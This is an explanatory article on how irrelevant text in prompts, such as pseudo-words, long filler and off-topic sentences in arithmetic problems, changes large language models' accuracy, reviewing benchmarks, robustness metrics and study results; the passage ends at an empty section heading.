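# How irrelevant text in a prompt affects the accuracy of large language models

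## What counts as irrelevant text, and how its effect is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it already has. The questions people give these models usually come with other text, such as an old conversation, a web page that a search tool fetched, a line telling the model to act as a lawyer, or a stray block of characters. A person doing arithmetic would mostly skip such material. Since at least 2017, researchers have studied whether language software does the same, and how often the extra text turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Their results differ a good deal, partly because they added different kinds of text and measured different things.

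### Tokens, prompts and benchmarks

Models process text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that one token of English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The prompt is all the text that the model receives before it starts to answer. It often includes a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message.

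At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next because of this randomness. Anthropic defines temperature as the parameter that controls it. According to the programming site Real Python, the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. If there are only two candidate tokens and the first scores one point higher, it is drawn 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. Even temperature 0 does not remove the variation completely, and experimenters cannot always choose it, since Anthropic's interface rejects any value but 1.0 for models newer than Claude Opus 4.6.

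Many models also generate reasoning text before they answer. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much they generate, and OpenAI's developer guide lists levels from "none" to "max". Experimenters like to switch reasoning off to isolate the prompt's effect, but they cannot do so with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI recommends for most reasoning work, because it no longer accepts "none".

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's accuracy is the share it gets right. Five benchmarks come up again and again:

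- GSM8K holds 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems in words. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.
- MATH500 is a random sample of 500 competition-level problems from a larger set, MATH. It goes back to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a study that used up the other MATH problems in training.
- MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, from law to physics, with 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave most of them ten answer options, in place of the four in the older MMLU.
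- GPQA consists of 448 expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled non-experts with web access get 34% right, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Its hardest 198 questions form a subset, GPQA Diamond.
- HumanEval, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), asks for short programs. It has 164 problems, and automatic tests (7.7 per problem on average) decide whether the program works.

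Some of these benchmarks have become too easy for the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) reports that the top systems score almost the same on HumanEval, and Vals AI, whose *GPQA Diamond* page lists a top score of 95.45%, no longer runs that test on new models. When a model already scores near the maximum, extra text can lower its score much more than raise it. Some benchmarks also contain faulty questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found 42% of GSM8K questions invalid. If the answer key is wrong, a model that switches from the key's answer to the correct one appears to get worse.

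### The definition and the kinds

An addition to a prompt is irrelevant if it neither changes the correct answer nor helps to find it. The first condition is fairly easy to check. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how models react to altered prompts, uses a similar condition, which requires that an alteration keep the expected answer the same and remove no information that the question needs. A language model judged samples of every alteration, and three experts checked the riskiest ones. Of the judged cases, 99.8% kept all the crucial information.

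The second half of the definition takes more judgement. "Helps" has to mean that the text would inform a reader about the problem or how to solve it. If it meant "raises the model's score", irrelevant text could never raise accuracy, by definition. "Let's think step by step" is therefore relevant, because it recommends a method. "You are a physicist" is a borderline case. It counts as irrelevant here because it contains no physics, though one could argue that it is relevant to a physics question.

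The table orders the kinds roughly from the least meaningful to the most, each added to the same sum. The answer is always 7.

| Kind of addition | The sum with the addition |
|---|---|
| None | Tom has 3 apples and buys 4 more. How many apples does he have? |
| Padding characters | . . . . . . . . Tom has 3 apples and buys 4 more. How many apples does he have? |
| Pseudo-words | xorvi tebqual wumf Tom has 3 apples and buys 4 more. How many apples does he have? |
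| Random real tokens | harbour ;) ing Tuesday un Tom has 3 apples and buys 4 more. How many apples does he have? |
| Off-topic sentence | The library closes early on Mondays. Tom has 3 apples and buys 4 more. How many apples does he have? |
| Distractor with a number | Tom has 3 apples and buys 4 more. His sister has 5 pears. How many apples does he have? |
| Persona prefix | You are a physicist. Tom has 3 apples and buys 4 more. How many apples does he have? |

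Of these, pseudo-words are best suited to an experiment because they carry the least meaning. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, which also introduced two of the measures below, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) made pseudo-words from three to eight random lowercase letters and discarded any string too common in English. Unfamiliar strings break into small tokens, so 10,000 tokens of this text came to about 21,000 characters, or about two characters per token, compared with four in ordinary English. Random real tokens are drawn from a model's vocabulary, so they include fragments of actual words in no sensible order. Whole web pages, which the same researchers also tested, may contain passages that happen to relate to the question.

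Off-topic sentences and distractors can overlap. Here a distractor is any addition that resembles the problem, and an extra number is enough to create that resemblance. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, filled templates such as one about somebody's shoe size, which has nothing to do with the problem but adds another number. The position of the added text also varies. Shi and colleagues put their sentence immediately before the final question, while Zhang and colleagues put the pseudo-words in a separate message before everything the user asks.

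Typos and paraphrases change the question itself, whereas irrelevant additions leave every word of it in place. Audits often report all of these together. A model may fail on a misspelt problem because it lost a word it needed, and a paraphrase may be easier or harder than the original, or mean something slightly different. Jia and Liang (2017) avoided paraphrasing in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* because, they argued, most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

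Jia and Liang's experiment is the usual starting point for this research. They took questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and added a sentence to the end of each paragraph. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer was John Elway. After they added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean and his jersey number in a "Champ Bowl", a system that had answered correctly changed its answer to "Jeff Dean". Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. On four systems, they also used a search program to build ten-word strings of gibberish designed to cause a wrong answer to each question, and the average fell to 7%. When a randomly chosen extra sentence was added, people's score fell only from 92.6% to 89.2%.

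Webson and Pavlick (2021) seemed to find the opposite. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* they asked models whether one sentence follows from another, and sometimes replaced the instruction with a remark about bonito flakes spoiling a soup stock. Given some solved examples, the models learned the task just as fast with this remark as with proper instructions. This may not be peculiar to models, since Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) found in a follow-up that people also cope well with irrelevant instructions. Both results can be right, because Jia and Liang wrote sentences that look like answers, and a remark about soup does not. Webson and Pavlick also compared overall accuracy, which can stay steady even when many individual answers change.

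### Average change, instability and the worst tail

Take a benchmark of n questions. For each question, let Δ be the model's chance of a correct answer with the addition minus its chance without it. Most studies report the average of these:

Average change = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Gains and losses cancel in this sum. Instability, one of the two measures from Zhang and colleagues, ignores the direction of each change:

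Instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δₙ|) / n

Their other measure, worst-tail degradation, covers only the questions that suffer most. Sort the changes from the most negative upwards, take the first m of them (usually a tenth of all questions), and reverse the sign so that a loss comes out positive:

Worst-tail degradation = −(Δ₍₁₎ + Δ₍₂₎ + … + Δ₍ₘ₎) / m

Four questions are enough to see how far the three can diverge.

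| Question | Chance of success alone | With the addition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 |

Accuracy is 0.6 in both columns, so the average change is 0. Instability is (0.4 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.2. The worst quarter is the first question alone, and its loss is 0.4. Someone who asks only question 1 would see the model go from usually right to right about half the time, a drop that the benchmark score does not show.

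The losses can also be calculated from the first two measures. Average change is gains minus losses and instability is gains plus losses, so subtracting average change from instability and halving the result gives the losses, here (0.2 − 0) / 2 = 0.1 per question. If the model almost never answers a question correctly, its accuracy on that question can barely fall, so low instability on a very hard benchmark may only reflect that limit. Instability can also understate the effect of a single addition when experimenters try several, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten different blocks of pseudo-words. They average over the additions before computing Δ, so if one block raises accuracy on a question and another lowers it, the effects cancel.

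### The noise floor

Nobody can observe a model's chance of success directly. Experimenters ask the same question many times and count, and counts vary by luck.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, whatever text surrounds it, and an experimenter asks the question 20 times with irrelevant text and 20 times without it. Each share of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 0.11. The difference between the two shares has a standard deviation √2 times as large, about 0.16, and its average absolute value is about 0.8 times that. The experimenter will therefore see an average gap of about 13 percentage points even though the text has no effect. This gap, called the noise floor, is about 7 points for a question the model has a 90% chance of getting right, and zero for one it always gets right.

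Testing more questions does not reduce the instability that chance produces, because absolute changes don't cancel out. Instability still averages 13 points over a thousand coin-toss questions. Chance has much less effect on average change, typically moving it by less than one point over 500 such questions. It affects worst-tail degradation the most, because that measure includes only the questions with the unluckiest results. Among 500 coin-toss questions, the worst tenth would appear to lose about 27 points. Jia and Liang saw the same effect with their human volunteers. When they scored each question by the worst result over as many as five versions, people appeared to lose 13.1 points, compared with 3.4 for a single random version. Many of the extra errors had nothing to do with the added sentences.

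Running each question only once per condition creates a bigger problem, because chance alone can cause a prediction flip, a change from right to wrong or wrong to right on a single question. If a model gets a question right half the time, its result will flip between two runs half the time by chance. Romanou and colleagues measured how much of the variation in correctness came from the question and how much from the prompt. Because they used single runs, they treat the prompt's share as an upper bound. Repeating each question addresses this problem, and some evaluators already do so. The research group Epoch AI, for example, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond.

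Zhang and colleagues collected 20 answers per question in each condition, then used the answers to prompts without any addition to estimate the floor, the average result that chance alone produces. They drew random answers from that pool, treated some as if they came from prompts with pseudo-words, and computed both measures, repeating this 1,000 times. They then subtracted the floor from the raw results. The correction is large. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, it removed 2.2 of the 4.6 points of raw instability.

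Subtracting the whole floor, however, removes too much when an addition has a large real effect, because chance then adds little to the absolute size of the change. The team therefore also measured the worst tail a second way, using half of the runs to pick the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss on them. On MMLU-Pro, this gave a worst-tail degradation 2 to 5 points higher than subtraction did for all eight models, which suggests that the subtracted figures are, if anything, slightly low.

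## Experiments that add nonsense words or filler text

Zhang and colleagues still found an effect after subtracting the noise floor. Adding pseudo-words barely changed the overall scores of the best model they tested, but it changed every model's chance of answering some individual questions correctly, sometimes by a lot. Earlier experiments with padding found large drops in average accuracy, and researchers still disagree about how much of the drop comes from length alone.

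### Ten thousand tokens of nonsense

The team generated ten blocks of pseudo-words, each 10,000 tokens long. They tested eight models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral and Google, comparing their answers with and without a block before the question. They took 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, of which GPT-4.1 gets about 4% right) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). They used 190 questions from GPQA Diamond, because a keyword filter removed eight that might have triggered the models' misuse rules. For most of the main results, the team turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting, and the prompt asked for an answer with a brief explanation.

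GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks. In other models, instability reached 13.6% and worst-tail degradation reached 53.2%. The table shows results for four of the eight models, in percentage points, after subtracting the noise floor.

| Model | MMLU-Pro: instability | MMLU-Pro: worst-tail degradation | GPQA Diamond: instability | GPQA Diamond: worst-tail degradation |
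|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 4.9 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 26.2 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8.4 | 47.3 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.9 | 17.6 | 13.6 | 21.6 |

The worst tenth of GPQA Diamond is only 19 questions, so the figures in the last column are imprecise. The team's second method uses separate runs to pick the worst questions and to measure the loss on them. It should give a result near zero if the nonsense has no effect. By this method, Mistral Large 3 lost 62 points on the worst tenth of GPQA Diamond, with a 95% confidence interval from 40 to 75. The whole interval is above zero in all 32 combinations of model and benchmark, although it starts at 0.4 for gpt-oss-120b on Humanity's Last Exam.

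The losses are also concentrated in a small share of the questions. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell by 2.1 points. Given its instability of 4.6, that drop reflects roughly 3.4 points of losses and 1.3 points of gains per question. The worst-affected tenth of the questions accounts for about 2.6 of the 3.4 points lost.

The individual failures look like ordinary mistakes. Asked which team came second in a Champions League group, GPT-5.4 correctly answered Liverpool when it saw the question alone, but answered Napoli when pseudo-words came first. Another question asked for the lowest price at which a manufacturer can sell a saw without a short-term loss, given $13 of direct costs and $10 of overhead. The answer is $13, since the overhead has to be paid anyway. GPT-5.4 wrongly added the two costs together when it saw the question alone, but answered correctly when pseudo-words came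 first.

A third example suggests how such changes come about. The question was 22 / 2 + 9, with 20 as option H. GPT-5.4 began its response with "A. 19" both with and without the nonsense. Without the nonsense, it then did the sum in its explanation, got 20, and switched to H. With the nonsense, it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. A model with reasoning turned off has to choose an option before it does any working, so its explanation can either correct or justify that first guess. This is only one example, but it is consistent with what happened when the team allowed the models to reason.

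### Which questions change

The added text tends to help or hurt a given model on the same questions each time, so chance alone does not explain the changes. The team split each model's runs at random into halves and compared the changes per question. The correlation between the halves, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro and was lowest on Humanity's Last Exam, at 0.50.

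Between models, however, the correlation was close to zero. Sampling noise weakens correlations, but not enough to explain this. On MMLU-Pro, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have been measured as at least 0.22. A developer can't find the fragile questions for one model by testing another, even one from the same company. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports a similar pattern with ordinary filler. In its experiments, legal multiple-choice questions appeared between two blocks of 10 or 30 irrelevant sentences, and the filler affected three OpenAI models differently, sometimes in opposite directions.

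Some questions produce unstable results in many models even when the prompt stays the same, whereas the questions affected by pseudo-words differ from model to model. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) compares the least stable items of ten model configurations in a benchmark of questions about documents. On average, 19% of one configuration's five least stable items were among another's ten least stable, compared with about 2% by chance.

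Zhang and colleagues did find one partial predictor, the model's own uncertainty. They measured it as s(1 − s), where s is the chance of a correct answer without any added text. The value is highest when the model gets a question right half the time and zero when it is always right or always wrong. Its correlation with the squared size of the change was 0.21, about half the maximum of 0.43 that measurement noise would have allowed. Its correlation with the direction of the change was close to zero. An uncertain model is therefore more likely to change its answer, but its uncertainty does not predict whether the change will help.

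Part of this could be arithmetic, since a chance of 50% has more room to change than one of 99%. The team repeated the analysis in log-odds, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and again found a correlation of 0.21. They also ran a simulation in which the nonsense shifted every question by the same amount in log-odds, and the correlation stayed between −0.02 and 0.04.

### Shorter and more natural additions

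People almost never put 10,000 tokens of random letters before a question, so the main experiment does not represent real prompts well.

Much shorter additions also reduce accuracy, which partly answers this objection. The team tried 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and found a noticeable effect even with 10, which is about three pseudo-words. Worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens for GPT-5.4 but stopped growing after 100 for GPT-5.5. Length also changed which questions suffered. For GPT-5.4, the per-question changes from adding 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those from adding 100, but only 0.08 with those from adding 10,000. Long blocks of nonsense evidently affect the model differently from short ones, not just more strongly.

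The team also replaced the pseudo-words with three other kinds of text: random real tokens, random web pages, and a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. All three caused instability and worst-tail degradation on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA Verified. The earlier questions caused the most instability on both benchmarks, probably because they resemble the task most closely. Pseudo-words produced the largest worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro but the smallest on SimpleQA Verified, so ordinary text can sometimes do more harm than nonsense.

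The overlap between the questions affected by different kinds of text was modest. The changes per question had an average correlation across kinds of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA Verified. Everyday material can also affect individual answers, but a test with pseudo-words would miss many of the questions that a web page affects. Some of the everyday material may be relevant by accident, and a series of answered questions can set a pattern that the model follows.

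### How reasoning and training change the effect

A little reasoning removes much of the harm from nonsense text. When the team raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from "none" to "low", the model wrote about 130 tokens of reasoning per question. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 81.2% to 87.9%, its average loss from the nonsense shrank from 2.1 points to 0.6, and instability and worst-tail degradation both fell sharply. Raising the effort from medium to high did not further reduce worst-tail degradation in GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4 mostly stopped making calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

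GPT-4.1 has no reasoning setting, so the team told it to think step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 22.7 to 3.7 on GPQA Diamond. It fell less on SimpleQA Verified, from 11.8 to 7.6, probably because working through a problem can expose a calculation error but helps less with recalling a fact. These results make the main table a limited guide to current practice, since people who use a reasoning model for hard questions usually leave the reasoning on.

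Post-training, which teaches a base model to answer questions and follow instructions after it has learned to continue text, can make a model more vulnerable to irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues tested open models on their own computers before and after this stage, adding 1,000 tokens of pseudo-words to 500 questions from MMLU, the older four-option test. They read the probability of the correct letter directly from the model, which avoids sampling noise. Worst-tail degradation rose from 24.5 points before post-training to 40.7 after in Google's Gemma 4 12B, and from 13.7 to 21.3 in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B.

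The Olmo 3 developers publish intermediate versions of their models, which allows a more detailed look at how instability develops during training. It appeared gradually during the first stage as the model improved, then rose substantially when the developers trained the model on example answers, even though accuracy hardly changed. The choice of data may matter too. Starting from one early version, extra training on question-and-answer text led to a worst-tail degradation of 20.0 points, compared with 16.1 for extra training on mathematics and code, though accuracy was similar.

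Some of this rise is unavoidable, because a model that is already guessing can't lose much accuracy. The early Olmo version scored 25.4%, about what guessing gives with four options. But Qwen3.5-9B scored almost the same before and after post-training (72.5% and 73.8%), so higher accuracy can't explain its larger losses. A possible reason, which the experiment does not test, is that post-training makes models more confident, so that a small disturbance inside the model changes the probability of an answer more.

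Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that models respond more consistently to varied prompts as they master a task, and are already reliable on older, easier ones. The two findings are compatible because a model that gets nearly every question right has few uncertain answers that could change, while post-training can make a model's answers less stable on a test it has not yet mastered.

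### Does length itself do harm?

The earlier experiments mostly measured average accuracy and found much larger losses. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, wrote true-or-false questions that depend on two facts. For example, if Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie, is Samantha younger than Julian? They then placed the facts within filler text. As the prompt grew from about 250 tokens to 3,000, the average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, fell from 92% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

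Two variations of the experiment gave unexpected results. Padding the prompt with passages from unrelated books usually lowered accuracy more than padding it with paragraphs similar to the key facts, although one would expect models to ignore the books more easily. Accuracy also fell when the padding consisted only of copies of the key paragraphs, so that nothing in the prompt was irrelevant, though it fell less for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. As prompts grew longer, models more often refused to answer, answered "false", or gave the answer before the reasoning meant to lead to it. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores, but its benefit grew with prompt length only for GPT-4.

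These models had to find two scattered facts before combining them, so the padding may just have made the facts harder to find. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put filler between a problem and its final question, and checked separately whether the model could recite both word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays in between, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B could recite both for 97% of the MMLU questions, but its accuracy still fell by 24 points.

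Next they replaced the essays with spaces, then moved the spaces in front of the whole problem, and finally masked the filler. A model draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Masking blocks attention to the filler but leaves the problem and the question as far apart as before. The table shows how many percentage points Llama lost with 30,000 extra tokens, from starting scores of about 63% on MMLU and 86% to 88% on GSM8K.

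| Extra tokens | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Essays between problem and question | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| Spaces between problem and question | 20.2 | 7.0 |
| Spaces before both | 19.4 | 7.1 |
| Masked filler between problem and question | 21.1 | 19.6 |

Du and colleagues concluded that length alone lowers accuracy, even with nothing to distract the model. Results for larger commercial models varied when the team added 30,000 spaces. GPT-4o lost 1 point on MMLU and 7 on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 lost 4 on MMLU and gained 6 on GSM8K. A Claude Sonnet model fell from 82% to 15% on MMLU, which is worse than guessing, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. The team ran each experiment only once.

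Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes the conclusion, arguing that the harm may come from masking itself, which leaves a long gap in the token numbering that did not occur in the model's training. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, made of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, and asked a small Qwen model for the code. At full length, the model got at least 96% right when the filler was visible and about half right when it was masked.

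Spaces are not neutral either. On MMLU, the small Qwen model scored 59.1% without filler and 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, but only 36.0% with the same number of tokens of whitespace. A long run of blanks is an unusual input and apparently a harmful one, which undermines both methods meant to isolate length. As Liu accepts, these results don't show that length is harmless in reasoning, because the MMLU test with visible neutral text stopped at 4,096 tokens and measured only average accuracy.

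Text that competed with the answer did ruin the retrieval scores. When Liu filled the space with statements of the same form, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%, and nearly all of the drop came from statements that gave the river a different code. These statements are not irrelevant in the sense used here, because they contradict the fact that the question asks for. Some filler even improves accuracy. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that many recent models score higher on arithmetic when the numbers from 1 to 100 come before the answer.

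### Irrelevant text can shorten a model's reasoning

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) looked more closely than these experiments did at what a reasoning model does with the extra text. In *Reasoning Shift*, they put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled "Old data", before each problem and counted the reasoning tokens that followed. The problems came from GPQA Diamond and IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems with short answers. All five models produced fewer reasoning tokens with the plays in the prompt than without them.

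| Model | IMOAnswerBench: reasoning length | IMOAnswerBench: accuracy (points) | GPQA Diamond: reasoning length | GPQA Diamond: accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −43% | −6.7 | −44% | −3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −32% | −5.7 | −44% | −1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −51% | −9.8 | −66% | −20.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −14% | −2.5 | −16% | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −21% | −4.0 | −31% | −3.6 |

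Two runs over 400 problems can differ by two or three points by chance alone, so the smaller losses of accuracy may mean little. The shortening of the reasoning is far too large and consistent to be chance. A few hundred tokens of filler, rather than 64,000, were enough to shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on MATH500 by 18%. Mathematical lemmas and proofs had almost the same effect as Shakespeare on the two models that the team tested with them.

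The plays in the prompt did not confuse the models, whose reasoning mentioned them briefly or not at all. The reasoning got shorter mostly because the models checked their answers less. On MATH500, adding the plays shortened Qwen3-32B's reasoning before its first candidate answer by 12%, from about 800 tokens to 700, and its reasoning after that point by 36%.

To test whether the plays caused this directly, the team took nearly finished reasoning, deleted the last 64 tokens, and had the model continue from the same point with or without irrelevant text in the prompt. Without it, 21% of the continuations ended the reasoning within the next 64 tokens. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, 46% did, and words such as "wait" and "alternatively" became rarer. The model was also more confident when the plays were present. When it rated partial solutions that it had written with the plays in the prompt,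 it gave the highest rating to 41% of them if the plays were removed and 85% if they were kept.

It is less certain whether shorter reasoning explains the lost accuracy. The losses were mainly on medium and hard problems, where checking should matter most, which supports the idea. But when an earlier, unrelated problem replaced the plays, Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning on GPQA Diamond became 74% shorter and its accuracy fell by less than one point. On programming problems, irrelevant text shortened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning by a third and lowered its accuracy by only one point.

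Forcing the models to reason more helped only partly. The team took the reasoning that Gemma 4 31B had written with the plays in the prompt and added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end. Accuracy on IMOAnswerBench rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when the plays stayed in the prompt and to 71.8% when the team removed them. The model scored 72.7% when it never saw the plays. The extra text therefore made the checks less effective as well as rarer. An instruction to reason with maximum effort raised the scores of Gemma and Qwen by three or four points but slightly lowered that of gpt-oss-120b.

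Rodionov and colleagues trained a version of Olmo 3 on examples that began with irrelevant text. The training did more to stop such text from shortening the model's reasoning than to stop it from lowering accuracy. With 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text in the prompt, the trained model's reasoning on MATH500 was almost as long as without it, but accuracy fell from 96.1% to 93.8%. The original model's accuracy had fallen from 94.5% to 91.4%.

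Adding pseudo-words did not shorten every model's reasoning. At high effort on MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-120b wrote 20% less reasoning after 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words, while GPT-5.5 wrote about the same amount and GPT-5.4 wrote 10% more. Since the pseudo-words still disrupted some answers from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 at that setting, shorter reasoning can't be the only cause of the disruption.

### Newer models

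Zhang and colleagues tested no Claude models, and the most recent OpenAI model they tested was GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra have therefore not been tested with pseudo-words.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from *GraphNIAH* (2026), a benchmark that hides facts about a network of connections in very long prompts. As the prompt grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy stayed between 38% and 44%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 71% to 60%, but the test was too small to rule out chance. The type of filler made no clear difference. However, the benchmark tests finding and combining facts, and it is scored only by average accuracy.

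Newer models still vary between identical runs. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) repeatedly asked models to find the main themes in the same customer comments. Claude Fable 5 was the most consistent of the models that qualified, but about 62% of its themes changed from one run to the next.

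## Experiments that add off-topic sentences to mathematics problems

Unlike pseudo-words or Shakespeare, a sentence about a neighbour's bus ride or some undersized fruit looks like part of an arithmetic problem, so a model has to work out from its meaning that it is irrelevant to the answer. Since 2023, experimenters have found that adding one such sentence can lower a model's accuracy by anything from a fraction of a point to more than 60 points, depending on the model and the sentence. Some of them take the large drops as evidence that language models do not really reason.

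### One extra sentence in 2023

Shi and colleagues created a test called GSM-IC by adding one sentence to each of 100 GSM8K problems. They varied three features of the added sentence. Its topic either matched the problem or did not. The person it mentioned was either connected with somebody in the problem, such as "Jeanne's neighbor", or a stranger. Its number was either within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution, or far outside that range. This produced 58,052 problems, and the team tested 4,000 of them, mostly on Codex, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family.

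The table shows the percentage of problems that Codex solved with each of four prompting methods. The last column shows the results when the prompt also included the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions."

| Prompting method | Original problems | With the extra sentence | With the sentence and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solved example with written reasoning | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 |
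| One solved example split into smaller questions | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 |
| One solved example written as a program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 |
| "Let's think step by step", no example | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.5 |

The original scores overstate the model's accuracy, because the team kept only problems that at least one of the methods had solved. If Codex had solved a problem by luck, almost any change to the text might have made it fail, so distraction may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

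The team also counted the problems that Codex solved with every version of the extra sentence. With written reasoning, Codex did so for only 6 of the 100 problems. This measure is strict because the sample held about 40 versions of each problem. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would get all 40 right for only about 13% of problems.

The added sentences lowered accuracy most when they resembled the problem. When Codex wrote out its reasoning, it solved 80.7% of the problems if the added sentence was off-topic and 63.1% if it matched the problem's topic. It solved 68.3% if the sentence mentioned a person connected to someone in the problem, compared with 76.6% if it mentioned a stranger. The size of the number in the sentence made less difference, with 70.2% solved if it was in the range of the problem's numbers and 74.6% if it was outside it.

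Codex sometimes gave a wrong answer without using the irrelevant number. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts Maria two months, so she spends $48 a year. The added sentence was about a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months. Codex multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96, leaving out both the ten and the two months. When it split the problem into smaller questions, it used the ten and answered $960.

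The instruction to ignore irrelevant information improved scores for all four methods, by at most 5.4 points. Showing the model a solved example that contained an irrelevant sentence had a similar effect, raising the score with written reasoning to 76.8%. Sampling 20 answers and taking the most common one worked much better, at 88.1%. For 99.7% of the problems, at least one of the 20 answers was correct.

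### A tempting number

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses additions that are harder to dismiss as irrelevant. Its test is called NoOp because the added clause requires no mathematical operation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, and the question is how many kiwis he has.

The table shows the problem worked out with two different additions. The addition containing "five" comes from NoOp, and the one containing "some" was made up for comparison.

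| Step | "but some of them were a bit smaller than average" | "but five of them were a bit smaller than average" |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's kiwis | 2 × 44 = 88 | 2 × 44 = 88 |
| The tempting mistake | No number to subtract | 88 − 5 = 83 |
| Correct total | 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 | 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 |
| Total after the mistake | (none) | 44 + 58 + 83 = 185 |

A solver who half-reads the first version is unlikely to make a mistake, because "some" gives no number to calculate with. The second version is worded like a clause that does call for subtraction, such as "but five of them were rotten". A solver who subtracts the small kiwis as if they were missing makes only that one mistake and does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both made this mistake and answered 185.

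GSM-Symbolic produces many versions of 100 GSM8K problems by changing the names and numbers. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on these ordinary versions and on NoOp. Every prompt began with eight solved examples.

| Model | Ordinary versions | NoOp | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | −15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | −28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | −31.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | −37.6 |
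| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 30.0 | −58.3 |
| Phi-3 mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | −62.7 |

Putting more relevant examples in the prompt did not reliably improve accuracy. The team gave some models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause, so only the numbers and the clause were new. Llama 3 8B did not improve by more than the usual variation, though some weaker models improved a lot. Llama's score also did not change when the eight examples came from other NoOp problems, with solutions that ignored the extra clause.

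### Sentences with and without numbers

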